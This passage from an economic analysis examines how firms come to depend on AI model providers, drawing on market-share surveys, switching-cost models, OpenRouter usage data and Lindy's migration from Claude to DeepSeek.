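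Bakos and Brynjolfsson (1993), in *From Vendors to Partners*, found that firms can choose to use only a few suppliers even when searching for them costs very little. Shahidi and colleagues expect AI agents to make vendors much cheaper to compare, but firms wouldn't necessarily use more vendors as a result.

But the explanation fits model providers badly, because they improve the same model for all their customers, whereas a parts maker may design a component for one carmaker. A wholesaler that spends $150,000 a year doesn't make its provider work any harder by promising to stay, though a customer large enough to get custom work might. The argument about specialist producers fits better, because training a frontier model costs far more than almost any customer could afford. Even so, it fits only half of what is happening, since a firm that replaces a vendor brings the software in-house and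 outsources only the writing of it.

Both theories also describe buyers that choose a few suppliers from many. Only a few companies make frontier models, so a firm can end up with one or two suppliers without choosing to limit itself or getting better service in return.

### A firm that replaces ten vendors

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) measures concentration by adding up the squares of suppliers' percentage shares. It ranges from near 0, when there are many tiny suppliers, to 10,000, when there is only one. Regulators use it for markets, but it can also measure how concentrated one firm's spending is.

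Suppose a firm pays 20 software vendors $50,000 each, or $1 million a year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Each vendor gets 5% of the spending, and 20 × 5² is 500. The firm then replaces ten of the products with its own software and pays one model provider $150,000 a year to write, maintain and help run it. Total spending falls by 35% to $650,000. The ten remaining vendors now get 7.69% each and the model provider gets 23.08%, so the index is:

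10 × 7.69² + 23.08² ≈ 1,124

Twenty equal suppliers would give an HHI of 500, and about nine would give 1,124. By this measure, the firm's spending is more than twice as concentrated as before, though it still has 11 suppliers.

Spending shares can understate dependence because a firm could lose more by going without a product than it pays for it. If the provider halved its prices, the firm would pay it $75,000 and the HHI would drop to about 926, but the firm would need the model just as much as before.

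We could count programs instead of dollars. At first, losing any one vendor stops one program in 20. If all ten home-built programs call the model whenever they run, losing the provider stops half of the firm's programs, and an HHI based on programs is 50² + 10 × 5², or 2,750. But if none of the ten calls a model, losing the provider stops none of them, and its 23% share of spending overstates the run-time dependence.

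### Who supplies the models

Two investment firms published estimates of model providers' market shares within two months of each other, and each ranked a company it had invested in first. The report *2025* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025), written for the Anthropic investor Menlo Ventures, estimated shares of business spending on model APIs, which a firm's own software uses to call a model, at 40% for Anthropic, 27% for OpenAI and 21% for Google. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), from the OpenAI investor Andreessen Horowitz, put OpenAI's share of large companies' spending on models at about 56%.

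The two surveys covered different buyers. Tully and colleagues asked 495 decision-makers at US companies how much of their AI work ran on each model. They weighted the answers by the size of each company and start-up application and checked the results against published revenue where they could. Wang and colleagues surveyed a non-random group of 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in revenue. They left out start-ups that sell AI coding tools, which use models heavily. Coding is Anthropic's strongest market, and Tully and colleagues estimated its share there at 54%, against 21% for OpenAI.

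Leaving out one such group can change which provider leads. Suppose large companies spend $6 billion on models, with 56% going to OpenAI and 20% to Anthropic. Coding start-ups spend $4 billion, with 10% going to OpenAI and 70% to Anthropic. OpenAI is far ahead among the large companies, but Anthropic leads across the full $10 billion, with 40% to OpenAI's just under 38%. These amounts are invented, but the example shows that both surveys could be roughly right.

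Timing doesn't explain the gap. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated that Anthropic's revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's 3.4-fold, so Anthropic's would gain roughly 31% on OpenAI's every three months. The Andreessen Horowitz results came out later, so they should have favoured Anthropic more. Still, growth this fast makes any estimate out of date within months. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that the executives Andreessen Horowitz surveyed expected OpenAI to take 53% of their spending in 2026, and Anthropic and Google 18% each.

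Several later figures come from organisations not known to have invested in Anthropic or OpenAI. Counterpoint Research's *Global LLM Adoption and Revenue Snapshot* puts Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI in worldwide revenue, including consumer revenue, for the first quarter of 2026. It gives two very different figures for Anthropic's revenue per user, so its other numbers may also contain mistakes. Ramp, a business payments company, tracks the bills of over 70,000 US customers, most of them fairly small. According to IT之家's *7月美国AI消费* (2026), 43.5% of businesses in Ramp's index paid Anthropic in July and 39.7% paid OpenAI. Google's 6.2% is probably too low, because some firms get its models as part of its office software.

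*69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary* (Marshall, 2026) reports a survey by the news outlet VentureBeat with a different leader, OpenAI. Of 162 firms that named a main platform for building AI agents, 53 chose OpenAI's, 39 Google's and only 18 Anthropic's. Firms may pay Anthropic mostly for coding and build their other agents on other platforms.

The next edition of the Menlo report, Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), puts Anthropic at 55% of API spending. The report draws on a September survey of nearly 400 US decision-makers, according to 岳 (2026) in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*.

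| Estimate | What it measures | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tully and colleagues, November 2025 | Business spending on model APIs | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Counterpoint Research, first quarter of 2026 | Worldwide revenue, consumers included | 31.4% | 29.0% | 12.1% |
| Ramp, July 2026 | US businesses that pay the company | 43.5% | 39.7% | 6.2% |
| Marshall, August 2026 | Main platform for building agents | 11% | 33% | 24% |
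| Menlo Ventures, September 2026 | Business spending on model APIs | 55% | 31% | 9% |

A business can pay several providers, so Ramp's percentages are not market shares. In the other rows, the two largest companies have a combined share of between 57% and 86%. The leading company differs by source, but in all of them a few companies have most of the market.

Firms that build their own software are especially likely to deal with a model provider directly. Menlo Ventures estimates that spending on model developers' own coding agents, such as Claude Code and Codex, grew from $1 billion to $24 billion in a year, while spending on all other coding tools grew 2.9-fold to $10 billion. The model developers' share of spending on coding tools therefore rose from a little under a quarter to about 71%.

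### Is the market becoming more concentrated?

Squaring Menlo's shares for the three largest providers gives an HHI of at least 2,770 for 2025 and 4,067 for 2026. By contrast, *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that the HHI of the market for running language models fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, as OpenAI's share dropped from 65% to 34%.

Du had no sales data and used a proxy to estimate market shares. Du estimates the Chinese developer DeepSeek's share at 13%, while Counterpoint Research puts it at 0.2% of worldwide revenue in the first quarter of 2026. DeepSeek's models are cheap, so Du's shares may be closer to shares of use than of revenue. Du calls a market with an HHI of 2,086 "moderately concentrated", based on an old cut-off of 2,500. US regulators set the cut-off for a highly concentrated market at 1,800 in their 2023 merger guidelines. The market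 would count as highly concentrated by that standard using either Du's shares or Counterpoint's revenue shares, which give an HHI of about 2,075.

Use can spread out while spending becomes more concentrated, and Menlo's data on open-weight models show this happening. Between 2025 and 2026, open-weight models' share of the tokens that US firms used rose from 11% to 19%, but 岳 reports that their share of spending on models fell from 6% to 4%. The average price was $0.13 per million tokens for open-weight models and $0.70 for the rest. At those prices, 19% of the tokens would account for about 4% of the money:

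(19 × 0.13) / (19 × 0.13 + 81 × 0.70) ≈ 4%

An insurer that ran its claims desk on a cheap open-weight model would add little to the spending figures, but the desk would depend on that model as much as on an expensive one. The supply of open-weight models is also concentrated. 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026) reports that 89% of what US firms spend on open-weight models goes to Chinese models, with 61% going to Kimi, Moonshot's family of models. This concentration matters less to a firm that already has a copy of the model, because the firm can keep running it whatever Moonshot does.

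The OECD's 2026 policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* calls the market for models "highly oligopolistic", meaning that a few sellers dominate it, but also describes strong competition among them. The number of companies developing language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding grew from 9 in January 2024 to 47 in April 2026. Over three years, the number of companies with a model on what the OECD calls the "AI Economic Frontier" rose from two to eight, and models tended to stay on it for only a few months.

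A model is on this frontier if no other offers the same quality for less money. Cheap, less capable models can qualify, so a firm with a difficult task may have fewer than eight suitable suppliers even though eight developers are on the frontier. The OECD also notes that reliable data on market shares are hard to get, which helps explain why the published estimates differ so much.

Model providers also share suppliers. The OECD cites estimates that in 2023 Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs, the chips that run most AI models, and the three largest cloud companies had 74% of the cloud market. A firm that uses two model providers may therefore still rely on one company's data centres for both.

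### Are software budgets moving to AI companies?

Dependence can move from vendors to model providers only if firms cut back on the vendors. The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software* cites data from Zip, which makes software that companies use to manage their purchases. AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Sierra accounted for 8% of the spending in that data. Zip also sells AI tools, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among its customers.

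The 8% covers more than model providers. It includes Cursor, which sells a coding tool, and Sierra, which sells customer-service agents. It also doesn't show whether firms cut spending on other vendors to pay for AI. If a firm with a $1 million software budget cut its spending on other vendors to $920,000 and spent $80,000 on AI, AI would make up 8% of the total. If it kept paying those vendors the full $1 million and added $87,000 for AI, the share would also be 8%.

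SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) reports that in Menlo's 2026 survey, 55% of the increase in AI spending came from new budgets, 22% from software budgets, and the rest from labour and other budgets. Of the 22%, 13 percentage points went to established software vendors whose customers converted existing licences into AI products, and only 9 went to newer companies built around AI. SaaStr, which invests in software companies, adds that Menlo found little evidence of firms replacing their systems of record.

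These answers could miss some cases where AI spending replaced software spending. If one department cancels a subscription and another gets a new AI budget, the second may report new money even though the firm paid for it with the savings. Menlo also estimates that AI slowed the growth of SaaS spending from 13% to 11%. In a market of more than $600 billion, that means vendors lose about $12 billion a year in sales, some of which probably comes from the skipped purchases found in McKinsey's survey.

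YipitData's *AI Early Adopter Series* looked at firms where any replacement of SaaS by AI should be easiest to find. The company, which sells data on business spending, took the 200 firms in its panel that spent the most on AI in February 2024 and kept the 100 that had increased that spending most by February 2026. It concluded that even in this group, AI was slowing spending on SaaS but not replacing it.

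Some firms replace a software vendor with a model provider. The Information reports that C1, a Minnesota company, was developing its own customer-records software with OpenAI's models. Across most firms, though, AI spending has so far mainly added to spending on vendors. AI spending may also be growing more slowly than Menlo's annual figures suggest. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reports that it rose by only 1.65% among Ramp's customers in October, which would compound to about 22% over a year.

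### The models inside vendors' products

A firm that buys all its software may already depend on a model provider, because many vendors build on the same models. Firms bought 76% of the AI applications they used in 2025, up from 53% a year earlier, and built the rest, according to Tully and colleagues. Wang and colleagues also found large companies shifting towards outside vendors' applications for most uses, and 65% of those companies preferred an established vendor's AI product when one was available. Their executives used Microsoft's Copilot more than any other product for general AI chat. Microsoft originally built Copilot on OpenAI's models, so a company using it could depend on OpenAI without having signed a contract with OpenAI.

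Vendors have also added AI features to older products, but Menlo's 2025 figures leave those features out. In the 2026 edition, established vendors dominate AI spending in some departments. SaaStr reports that ServiceNow gets 91% of AI spending in IT and Workday gets 68% in HR.

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many software vendors rely on each model provider. Menlo's shares of API spending are a rough substitute, since they include what start-ups pay for the models inside their products. If ten vendors each used one provider and chose in proportion to the 2026 shares, five or six would use Anthropic, three OpenAI and one Google. The real numbers could be quite different, because a few heavy buyers can account for much of the spending.

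Some vendors avoid the largest providers. Cursor built on a Chinese open-weight model and trained it further with help from another company, Fireworks, according to 观察者网. But few others had the skills or desire to do this. In 2026, 10% of developers working with AI had trained an existing model further, up from 6% in 2025, and 91% of them relied on outside partners.

Depending on a model through a vendor is often less serious than depending on it directly. If payroll software includes a chatbot that answers questions about holidays, the chatbot can fail and staff still get paid. A vendor can also send requests to several models and spread the cost of keeping a backup ready over all its customers. But the customer may not know which model a product uses, and has no say if the vendor changes it.

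Vendors also use coding agents to write their own software. Tully and colleagues found that half of developers used AI coding tools every day in 2025, and the share has probably grown since. Even a product with no AI features may therefore depend on a model provider for its development, though the vendor usually has more programmers than its customers do to maintain the product without a model provider.

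The firm that replaced ten of its 20 vendors might therefore have been less independent at the start than it appeared from its payments. Suppose eight of its original 20 products could not work without the model provider it later chose. Losing that provider would have stopped those eight even before the change, although the firm paid it nothing. Suppose also that the firm replaces four of the eight. Losing the provider would then stop 14 programs if all ten home-built ones call the model when they run, and four if none do. The HHI of the firm's spending is 1,124 either way. To find out how exposed it is, the firm would have to ask each vendor which models its product calls and what still works without them.

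## How hard is it to change model provider?

Relying on one model provider is much less risky for a firm that can leave cheaply. A firm gains by moving if its saving over the period it plans for exceeds its switching cost plus any loss of quality:

s × t > C + q × t

Here s is the yearly saving and t is the number of years in the planning period. C is the switching cost, what a customer must spend or lose to change supplier, and q is the yearly cost of weaker output, such as staff time spent correcting mistakes.

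Suppose, with invented numbers, that a firm pays its provider $1 million a year and could use another model for 90% less. Moving would cost $500,000, mostly for adapting prompts, testing the results and repeating the security review. The firm would save $75,000 a month and recover the cost of moving in less than seven months. If the cheaper model's output is worse, the move takes longer to pay off.

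| Yearly cost of weaker output | Net yearly saving | Time to recover $500,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | $900,000 | 6.7 months |
| $300,000 | $600,000 | 10 months |
| $700,000 | $200,000 | 30 months |
| $900,000 or more | None | Never |

A payback time of 30 months is risky in this market. The current provider may cut its price in the meantime, or another company may release a better model, and the firm would then have paid for a migration it didn't need.

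Small firms may find it harder to justify switching providers, because the cost of tests and security reviews doesn't shrink in proportion to the bill. A firm that pays $60,000 a year for a model might still have to spend $100,000 on moving. If the new provider charged 90% less, the firm would need 22 months to recover that money.

### Why suppliers discount first and charge more later

Paul Klemperer's *Markets with Consumer Switching Costs* (1987) analyzes how switching costs affect prices. In its model, suppliers compete hard for customers who haven't chosen a supplier yet, because they will later pay extra to avoid switching.

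Suppose, again with invented numbers, that serving a customer costs any supplier $100,000 a year, that the customer needs the service for two years, and that changing supplier costs the customer $60,000. In the second year a rival would charge $100,000, so the current supplier can charge almost $160,000 without losing the customer. Suppliers expect this extra $60,000, so they compete to win the customer by cutting the first-year price to $40,000. The customer pays $200,000 in total, the same as if switching were free, but its bill quadruples in the second year.

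Klemperer didn't expect suppliers to always give back the whole gain through early discounts. Customers who foresee the later price rise are less tempted by a discount, so suppliers compete less hard for them.

Joseph Farrell and Carl Shapiro, in *Dynamic Competition with Switching Costs* (1988), modelled a market where new customers keep arriving while old ones remain. If a supplier must charge everyone the same price, a discount for newcomers also goes to customers who would have stayed anyway. In their model, a supplier with many existing customers therefore keeps its price high and lets a rival take the newcomers.

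The later price rise hasn't shown up much in model providers' list prices. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025) found in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that closed models, whose developers keep the parameters private, mostly stay at their launch price while they are on sale. New versions often start at about the same price as the ones they replace. A provider can still charge a customer more without raising its list prices, by ending a discount or a subsidised subscription.

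### How firms divide their use between models

Demirer and colleagues took daily token counts for 2025 from the public pages of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can reach hundreds of models through a single interface. They also used data from Microsoft's Azure cloud to follow individual firms from July 2023 to June 2025. Two of the four economists work at Microsoft and one has a post at Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

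The leading model on OpenRouter usually kept its lead for only a few months. The ten most popular models in December 2025 handled about 60% of tokens, and none of them had been available in February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each had the largest share at some point in the year.

Much of this turnover was between models from the same company, though. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while OpenAI's and Google's models were hardly affected. A firm can therefore change models several times a year without changing provider. Customers do sometimes switch providers. Programmers on OpenRouter mostly preferred Anthropic's models until xAI released a fast, cheap coding model in August 2025.

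In the Azure data, the share of firms using more than one model in a given month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to almost 50% two years later. But most of those firms gave over 90% of their use to a single model. Together with the firms that used only one, they made up more than three-quarters of all firms. Demirer and colleagues conclude that most firms using several models were experimenting, not regularly using different models for different tasks.

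These figures count models, not providers, and the only widely used models on Azure at the time were OpenAI's. A firm that used two of them counts as multi-homing even if OpenAI was its only provider. A firm that reached OpenAI through Azure and Anthropic through Amazon might appear to use just one model. So we can't tell from the study how many firms had a second provider.

Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a revised version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026. It uses only the OpenRouter data, and its abstract no longer mentions multi-homing. It still reports that open-weight models cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on a combined test of reasoning, science and coding.

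That is the same discount as in the $1 million example, and most users didn't take it. The 2025 version reports that open-weight models' share of tokens was consistently below 30%, but its weekly figures show the share rising from 25% in January to 45% in August, then falling back to 25% in December.

### Lock-in or preference?

A firm that uses one model may be locked in, or it may have found the model it likes best. OpenRouter helps distinguish the two because changing models there takes little more than changing a name in the code. Use on OpenRouter is still often very concentrated within single types of work, which suggests that technical obstacles aren't the main reason firms stay with one model. For translation, Demirer and colleagues calculated an HHI, a measure of concentration with a maximum of 10,000, of almost 8,000. Most users doing translation had apparently settled on the same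 company's models, although they could easily have switched.

In *Demand for LLMs*, an earlier study of the same marketplace, Fradkin (2025) describes a case where users seemed to ignore both price and test scores. In spring 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million tokens read and scored 60.4% on the Aider coding test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Claude was still the most popular model in two large coding applications, Cline and Roo Code. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have been better in ways the test didn't measure, that programmers may have trusted the brand, or that the applications may have worked better with it. Only the last is a switching cost, and the applications' developers would have to deal with it.

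In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, gives more weight to switching costs. Between May and September 2025, closed models on OpenRouter cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open-weight models $0.23, but the closed models still handled roughly 80% of tokens. Taboga thinks users were paying for reliability and integration with other software, and to avoid the cost of migrating.

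When people work alongside a model, its reliability alone could explain a large price premium. Taboga cites a developer's estimate that an hour of AI-assisted coding costs about $10 with a leading US model and less than 50 cents with one from DeepSeek. If, for illustration, the developer's time costs $80 an hour, the DeepSeek model costs more overall once it wastes about seven more minutes of each hour than the US model does.

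Users also seem to distinguish sharply between open-weight and closed models. *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market* (Lisk, 2026), a student study, grouped each provider's models by price class and estimated how demand shifts when one group's price rises. After a 10% price rise, demand for another group of the same kind, open or closed, grew by an average of 1.3%, while demand for a group of the other kind grew by less than 0.1%. The ratio is about 15 to 1, though the margin of error runs from 10 to 49. Changing the model name in the code is equally easy in both cases, so a preference for one kind of model is the more likely explanation. Closed providers probably faced their most serious competition at the time from other closed providers.

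Comparing new customers with existing ones would be a better test. Suppose 60% of a provider's potential customers already use it, and 60% of new customers with similar work choose it too. That suggests customers prefer the provider, because the new ones would lose nothing by choosing another. If only 30% of the new customers choose it, switching costs are probably keeping many of the existing ones. None of these studies made this comparison, and they couldn't have made it with OpenRouter's public data, which are mostly totals.

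More recent totals do look a little like Farrell and Shapiro's model. Taboga reports that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2026 but only 23% in July. Use of these models still almost tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, while use of all other models grew more than fifteenfold. These four companies may have kept most of their existing work while new work went to cheaper rivals, though some customers certainly switched.

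OpenRouter is also a small and unusual part of the market. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that it covers just under 1% of the market, and many of its users are start-ups and programmers. Among US firms in general, open-weight models accounted for only 19% of tokens in 2026, according to Menlo Ventures.

### Lindy's move from Claude to DeepSeek

Lindy, a San Francisco start-up with about 25 employees, sells AI assistants that manage email and calendars. Its chief executive, Flo Crivello, told reporters that Anthropic had become Lindy's largest expense, costing more than its payroll. In June 2026 Crivello announced that Lindy had moved all its traffic to DeepSeek-V4, which was "just 10x cheaper", according to NPR's *American AI is expensive. Some startups are turning to cheap Chinese models* (2026).

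The company's engineers describe a slightly smaller move. Škvorc, in *Migrating from Claude to DeepSeek*, says that Lindy moved most of the model traffic it manages off Claude and Google's Gemini. The cost of that traffic fell by about 90%.

Lindy first tried candidate models on a fixed set of test cases. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, passed these tests but then failed with real users. Scores also varied with the company running the model. Lindy therefore sent DeepSeek a small part of its live traffic, tested the results, and increased the share only while they remained good. It also checked whether customers kept using the product, because people may use a slightly worse assistant less without complaining. Its engineers wanted at least a few weeks of this data before they trusted the new model.

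By the switching rule, Lindy had an unusually strong case for changing provider. If it saved $3 million a year (an invented figure, though news reports put the saving in the millions), even a $500,000 migration would have paid for itself in two months. The company also had engineers who work with models every day and enough users to detect a drop in quality. An insurer that spends a few thousand dollars a month on models doesn't have the same incentive or staff.

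Lindy could also move back. The Decoder's *AI startup Lindy ditched Claude entirely for Deepseek* reports that Crivello would return to Anthropic if it cut its prices. Most of the testing system would still be useful, so a second move should cost less than the first. *Businesses are experimenting with cheaper Chinese AI models* (Sataua, 2026) describes other companies trying cheaper models from DeepSeek and Alibaba. Such experiments don't always end in a full move.

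### Will switching get easier or harder?

Klein and Wieczorek expect firms to be able to "switch providers instantly", because small tools are now cheap enough to discard. They mean providers of specialised agents, such as legal research agents, but their reasoning would apply to models too if everything a firm built around a model were as cheap to discard.

Another part of their paper gives reason to doubt that switching would be instant. They expect a specialised agent to improve as it collects a customer's emails, contracts and corrections, and they consider this knowledge the agent's main protection against competitors. A customer who left would have to give up that knowledge or find a way to take it with them.

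In the 2026 essay *Up the Stack*, Narayanan and Kapur agree that moving from one model to another costs very little today. This is a serious problem for model developers. If customers see their products as interchangeable, competition pushes the price of a token down to the cost of producing it, leaving little to pay for data centres and training. Narayanan and Kapur put the investment in AI infrastructure at $4 trillion to $8 trillion by the early 2030s. To recover the lower amount over five years, the industry would need $800 billion of profit a year, which at a 5% profit margin requires $16 trillion in yearly revenue.

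They conclude that providers will try to earn their profits from products built on top of the models, where they can make it more expensive for customers to leave. Claude Code and ChatGPT are early examples of such products. Business software companies already use some of the same methods to keep customers.

A product that becomes part of a customer's daily work can accumulate conversations, documents, procedures and custom settings that are hard to replace, even though the model itself is easy to replace. Narayanan and Kapur's most extreme example is a "digital worker" that belongs to every team in a company. They see a first version of this in Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. They argue that unless the customer can export what such a worker has learned, it is an employee that nobody can fire. Model providers face an obstacle, however, because much of the data they would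 need is in systems run by Salesforce, Workday and SAP.

Providers would also like other companies to build on their products, as developers did for Windows, but this has worked badly so far. OpenAI's store for customised versions of ChatGPT was unsuccessful, and Claude has too few add-ons to keep many customers from leaving. Training on customers' data could have a stronger effect, since a model trained on one bank's data may serve other banks better. Most firms refuse to allow this, though a provider might need only one willing customer in each industry.

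Contracts can lock customers in more directly, through multi-year terms, minimum spending and prepaid credits. A firm that leaves with $300,000 of unused credits loses them, which adds $300,000 to C in the switching rule. Experienced buyers can refuse such terms, and competition regulators can easily find them in a contract. Google and Microsoft can also include AI in office software that a firm already pays for, which makes a separate assistant look expensive.

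Habits also make switching harder. Employees who learn one company's agent may forget how to do the work without it, and some become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back. Narayanan and Kapur add that buyers often can't judge the quality of writing or advice even after they receive it, so they stay with a supplier they trust. Such a firm doesn't know q in the switching rule, so staying is the cautious choice.

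Their last method, charging for results, would let a provider earn more from the customers who stay, but it wouldn't stop customers from leaving. The provider might, for example, take a fee for each support request an agent resolves. Customers could then put several problems into one request to lower their bills, and the provider could close requests without solving them to collect more fees. Narayanan and Kapur don't expect this kind of pricing to spread soon.

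Narayanan and Kapur support their forecast with the history of other industries and providers' plans. They don't measure whether switching costs have risen, and they have doubts about several of the methods. Stored knowledge seems the most likely to make switching hard, because it builds up without anyone planning it.

Klein and Wieczorek's forecast differs from Narayanan and Kapur's, but they largely agree that the outcome depends on who controls the layer between a firm's systems and its agents, and on whether the shared standards are open. Klein and Wieczorek warn that a company controlling this layer could become a gatekeeper, especially if it also controls the standards. Narayanan and Kapur accept that open standards could keep the layer easy to replace, which would let customers and the companies that install AI for them keep more of the gains.

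### What makes leaving cheaper

Routers such as OpenRouter send a firm's requests to the model the firm chooses, and can switch to another if that one is unavailable. OpenRouter charges 5.5% on the credits a customer buys, or $55,000 on a $1 million purchase. Using a router saves the firm from maintaining a separate connection to every provider, but the firm then depends on the router as well. Routers also handle only the easiest part of a migration. Lindy's engineers dismissed the gradual transfer of traffic as plumbing and said the interesting work was proving the new model was good enough.

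*Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that providers have their own formats for connecting models to tools, so a firm may need to write adapters when it switches. The Model Context Protocol, a shared protocol for these connections, reduces this work but doesn't eliminate it, because login systems and the choice of models can still differ between the products that use it.

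He and colleagues also count discounts on text a provider has already processed as a reason to stay with that provider. By their figures, Anthropic charged 125% of the normal price the first time it stored text and 10% when the text was reused. At a normal price of $10 per million tokens, resending 100,000 tokens of stored instructions costs 10 cents, while sending them for the first time to a new provider with the same prices would cost $1.25. Switching therefore costs the firm an extra $1.15 for each set of instructions, which is trivial unless it has a great many sets.

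A firm's own tests are probably the most useful preparation, because they measure how much quality it would lose by switching. The insurer whose claims desk receives 1,000 claims a day could run its current model and a cheaper one on 1,000 old claims. Suppose the current model disagrees with the clerks' final decisions on 40 of them and the cheaper one on 60. Over 250 working days, the cheaper model would make 5,000 more errors. If each costs $30 in staff time to correct, q is $150,000 a year. The insurer can use the same test for every new model, though Lindy's experience with Kimi K2.5 suggests that it should also try a model on some live claims before moving the rest.

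Some of the preparation for using a model has little to do with software. Demirer and colleagues, quoted in asator's *KI ist anders*, write that adopting a model takes only an API key and a few lines of code, but a hospital introducing AI diagnosis must also redesign its procedures, obtain regulatory approval and retrain staff. A hospital that changed models would probably have to repeat some of this work, which a router can't do.

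### Open-weight models as a second source

A firm that uses an open-weight model can change the company that runs it and keep the same model. In late 2025, Demirer and colleagues found 14 open-weight models that at least ten companies offered, while most closed models were available from only one. Prices for the same open-weight model varied widely, so a firm could save money by shopping around, whereas closed models cost nearly the same wherever a firm bought them.

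An open-weight model can also help a firm that never uses it. He and colleagues argue that a believable alternative limits what a closed provider can charge, even if no customer moves. Suppose the firm with the $1 million bill plans one year ahead. Switching would cost it $100,000 in fees, $500,000 for the migration and an expected $200,000 from weaker output, or $800,000 in total. A provider that knows this has a reason to offer a discount of about 20%. If the firm has already done most of the testing and has only $100,000 of migration work left, the total drops to $400,000 and the firm's bargaining position is much stronger.

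The saving is smaller for work that needs a model close to the frontier. When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, its tokens cost 70% less than those of Claude Fable 5. But it used a lot of tokens, and Taboga reports that running a standard set of tests on it cost only 57% less. It was also less than half as fast. At a 57% saving, our firm would need ten and a half months to recover its $500,000, even with no loss of quality.

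A second source also needs enough computers. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers because it couldn't meet demand. Other companies can run a model once its parameters are public, but Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion, is far too large for most firms to run on their own machines.

US policy could make new Chinese models scarcer. Since November 19, 2026, a US rule has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Chinese developers had used data centres abroad to get around limits on importing the chips. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in November that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to data centres abroad.

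Another dispute is over distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect about 16 million exchanges with Claude. Moonshot has neither confirmed nor denied that such data went into Kimi K3. US providers now try to detect and block such collection, and they hide much of their models' reasoning.

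It isn't clear how much a successful crackdown would slow Chinese developers. Taboga argues that copying works poorly for long tasks. If an imitating model has a 1% chance of departing from the original's behaviour at each step, it has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of doing so at least once in 100 steps. Once it does, it faces a situation it has no example for. A model that handles long tasks well has therefore probably learned from more than copied answers, though Taboga considers the question open.

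A firm could keep running a model it already has, but that model would fall further behind as closed ones improved, so q would rise every few months and the threat to leave would become less believable. Some governments also restrict Chinese models directly. Australia, for example, has banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems. Firms can get open-weight models from OpenAI, Google and Nvidia instead, but OpenAI and Google have an obvious reason not to give away anything as good as the models they sell.

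## Can model providers raise prices or favour their own products?

A customer's cheapest alternative limits what a provider can charge. In the five-year example, building a program with agents cost as little as $210,000, while renting one cost $300,000. If only one company sold capable models, it could add almost $90,000 to the firm's model bill before the firm went back to renting. If a second provider offered an equally good model at the old price, the first could raise the bill only by about what switching would cost the firm.

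A provider can also treat some customers worse without raising its prices. Many of its customers sell software, some of which competes with the provider's own products. Foreclosure is when a supplier denies an input to customers it competes with, or gives them a worse one.

### Who keeps the gain from AI

*Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025), a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, treats AI as an input that businesses buy from a supplier with market power. In its main model, one foreign supplier sells to many competing firms. The supplier charges a usage fee for each unit a firm produces with AI and can also charge each firm a fixed access fee. Token prices resemble the usage fee, and subscriptions the access fee.

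A firm adopts AI only if it does at least as well as it would by working the old way. The highest usage fee it will accept is:

p = c × (F / (F + φ))^(1/(σ − 1)) − w

c is the cost of making one unit the old way, and w is the cost per unit of the workers a firm still needs when it uses AI. φ is the access fee, and F is the firm's other fixed costs. σ measures how readily buyers switch between competing firms' products.

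Suppose, with invented numbers, that a unit costs $100 to make the old way and that a firm using AI still needs $40 of labour per unit. If the supplier charges no access fee, it can charge up to $60 per unit, which returns the firm's costs to $100 and gives the supplier the whole gain. If competition between suppliers cut the per-unit charge to $10, the unit would cost $50. In the economic model, new firms would then enter until profits disappeared, so the saving would soon pass to customers through lower prices and a wider choice of products.

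A monopolist usually charges the highest fees that firms will accept. If a regulator caps either the usage fee or the access fee, the monopolist can raise the other. For example, if the fixed cost is $70,000, σ is 2, and the regulator caps the usage fee at $30, the formula allows an access fee of $30,000, because $100 × 70,000/100,000 − $40 is $30. Athey and Scott Morton therefore think a regulator would have to control both fees.

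They also worry that workers displaced by AI can lose twice, first from lower wages and then from higher prices. Once firms have adopted AI, a somewhat higher fee for it doesn't lead them to rehire those workers, but it does make the firms' products more expensive.

The economic model shows what a single supplier could do, but it doesn't estimate how much market power today's providers have. Athey and Scott Morton say that open models and fast followers may limit that power.

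### Cheaper tokens and larger bills

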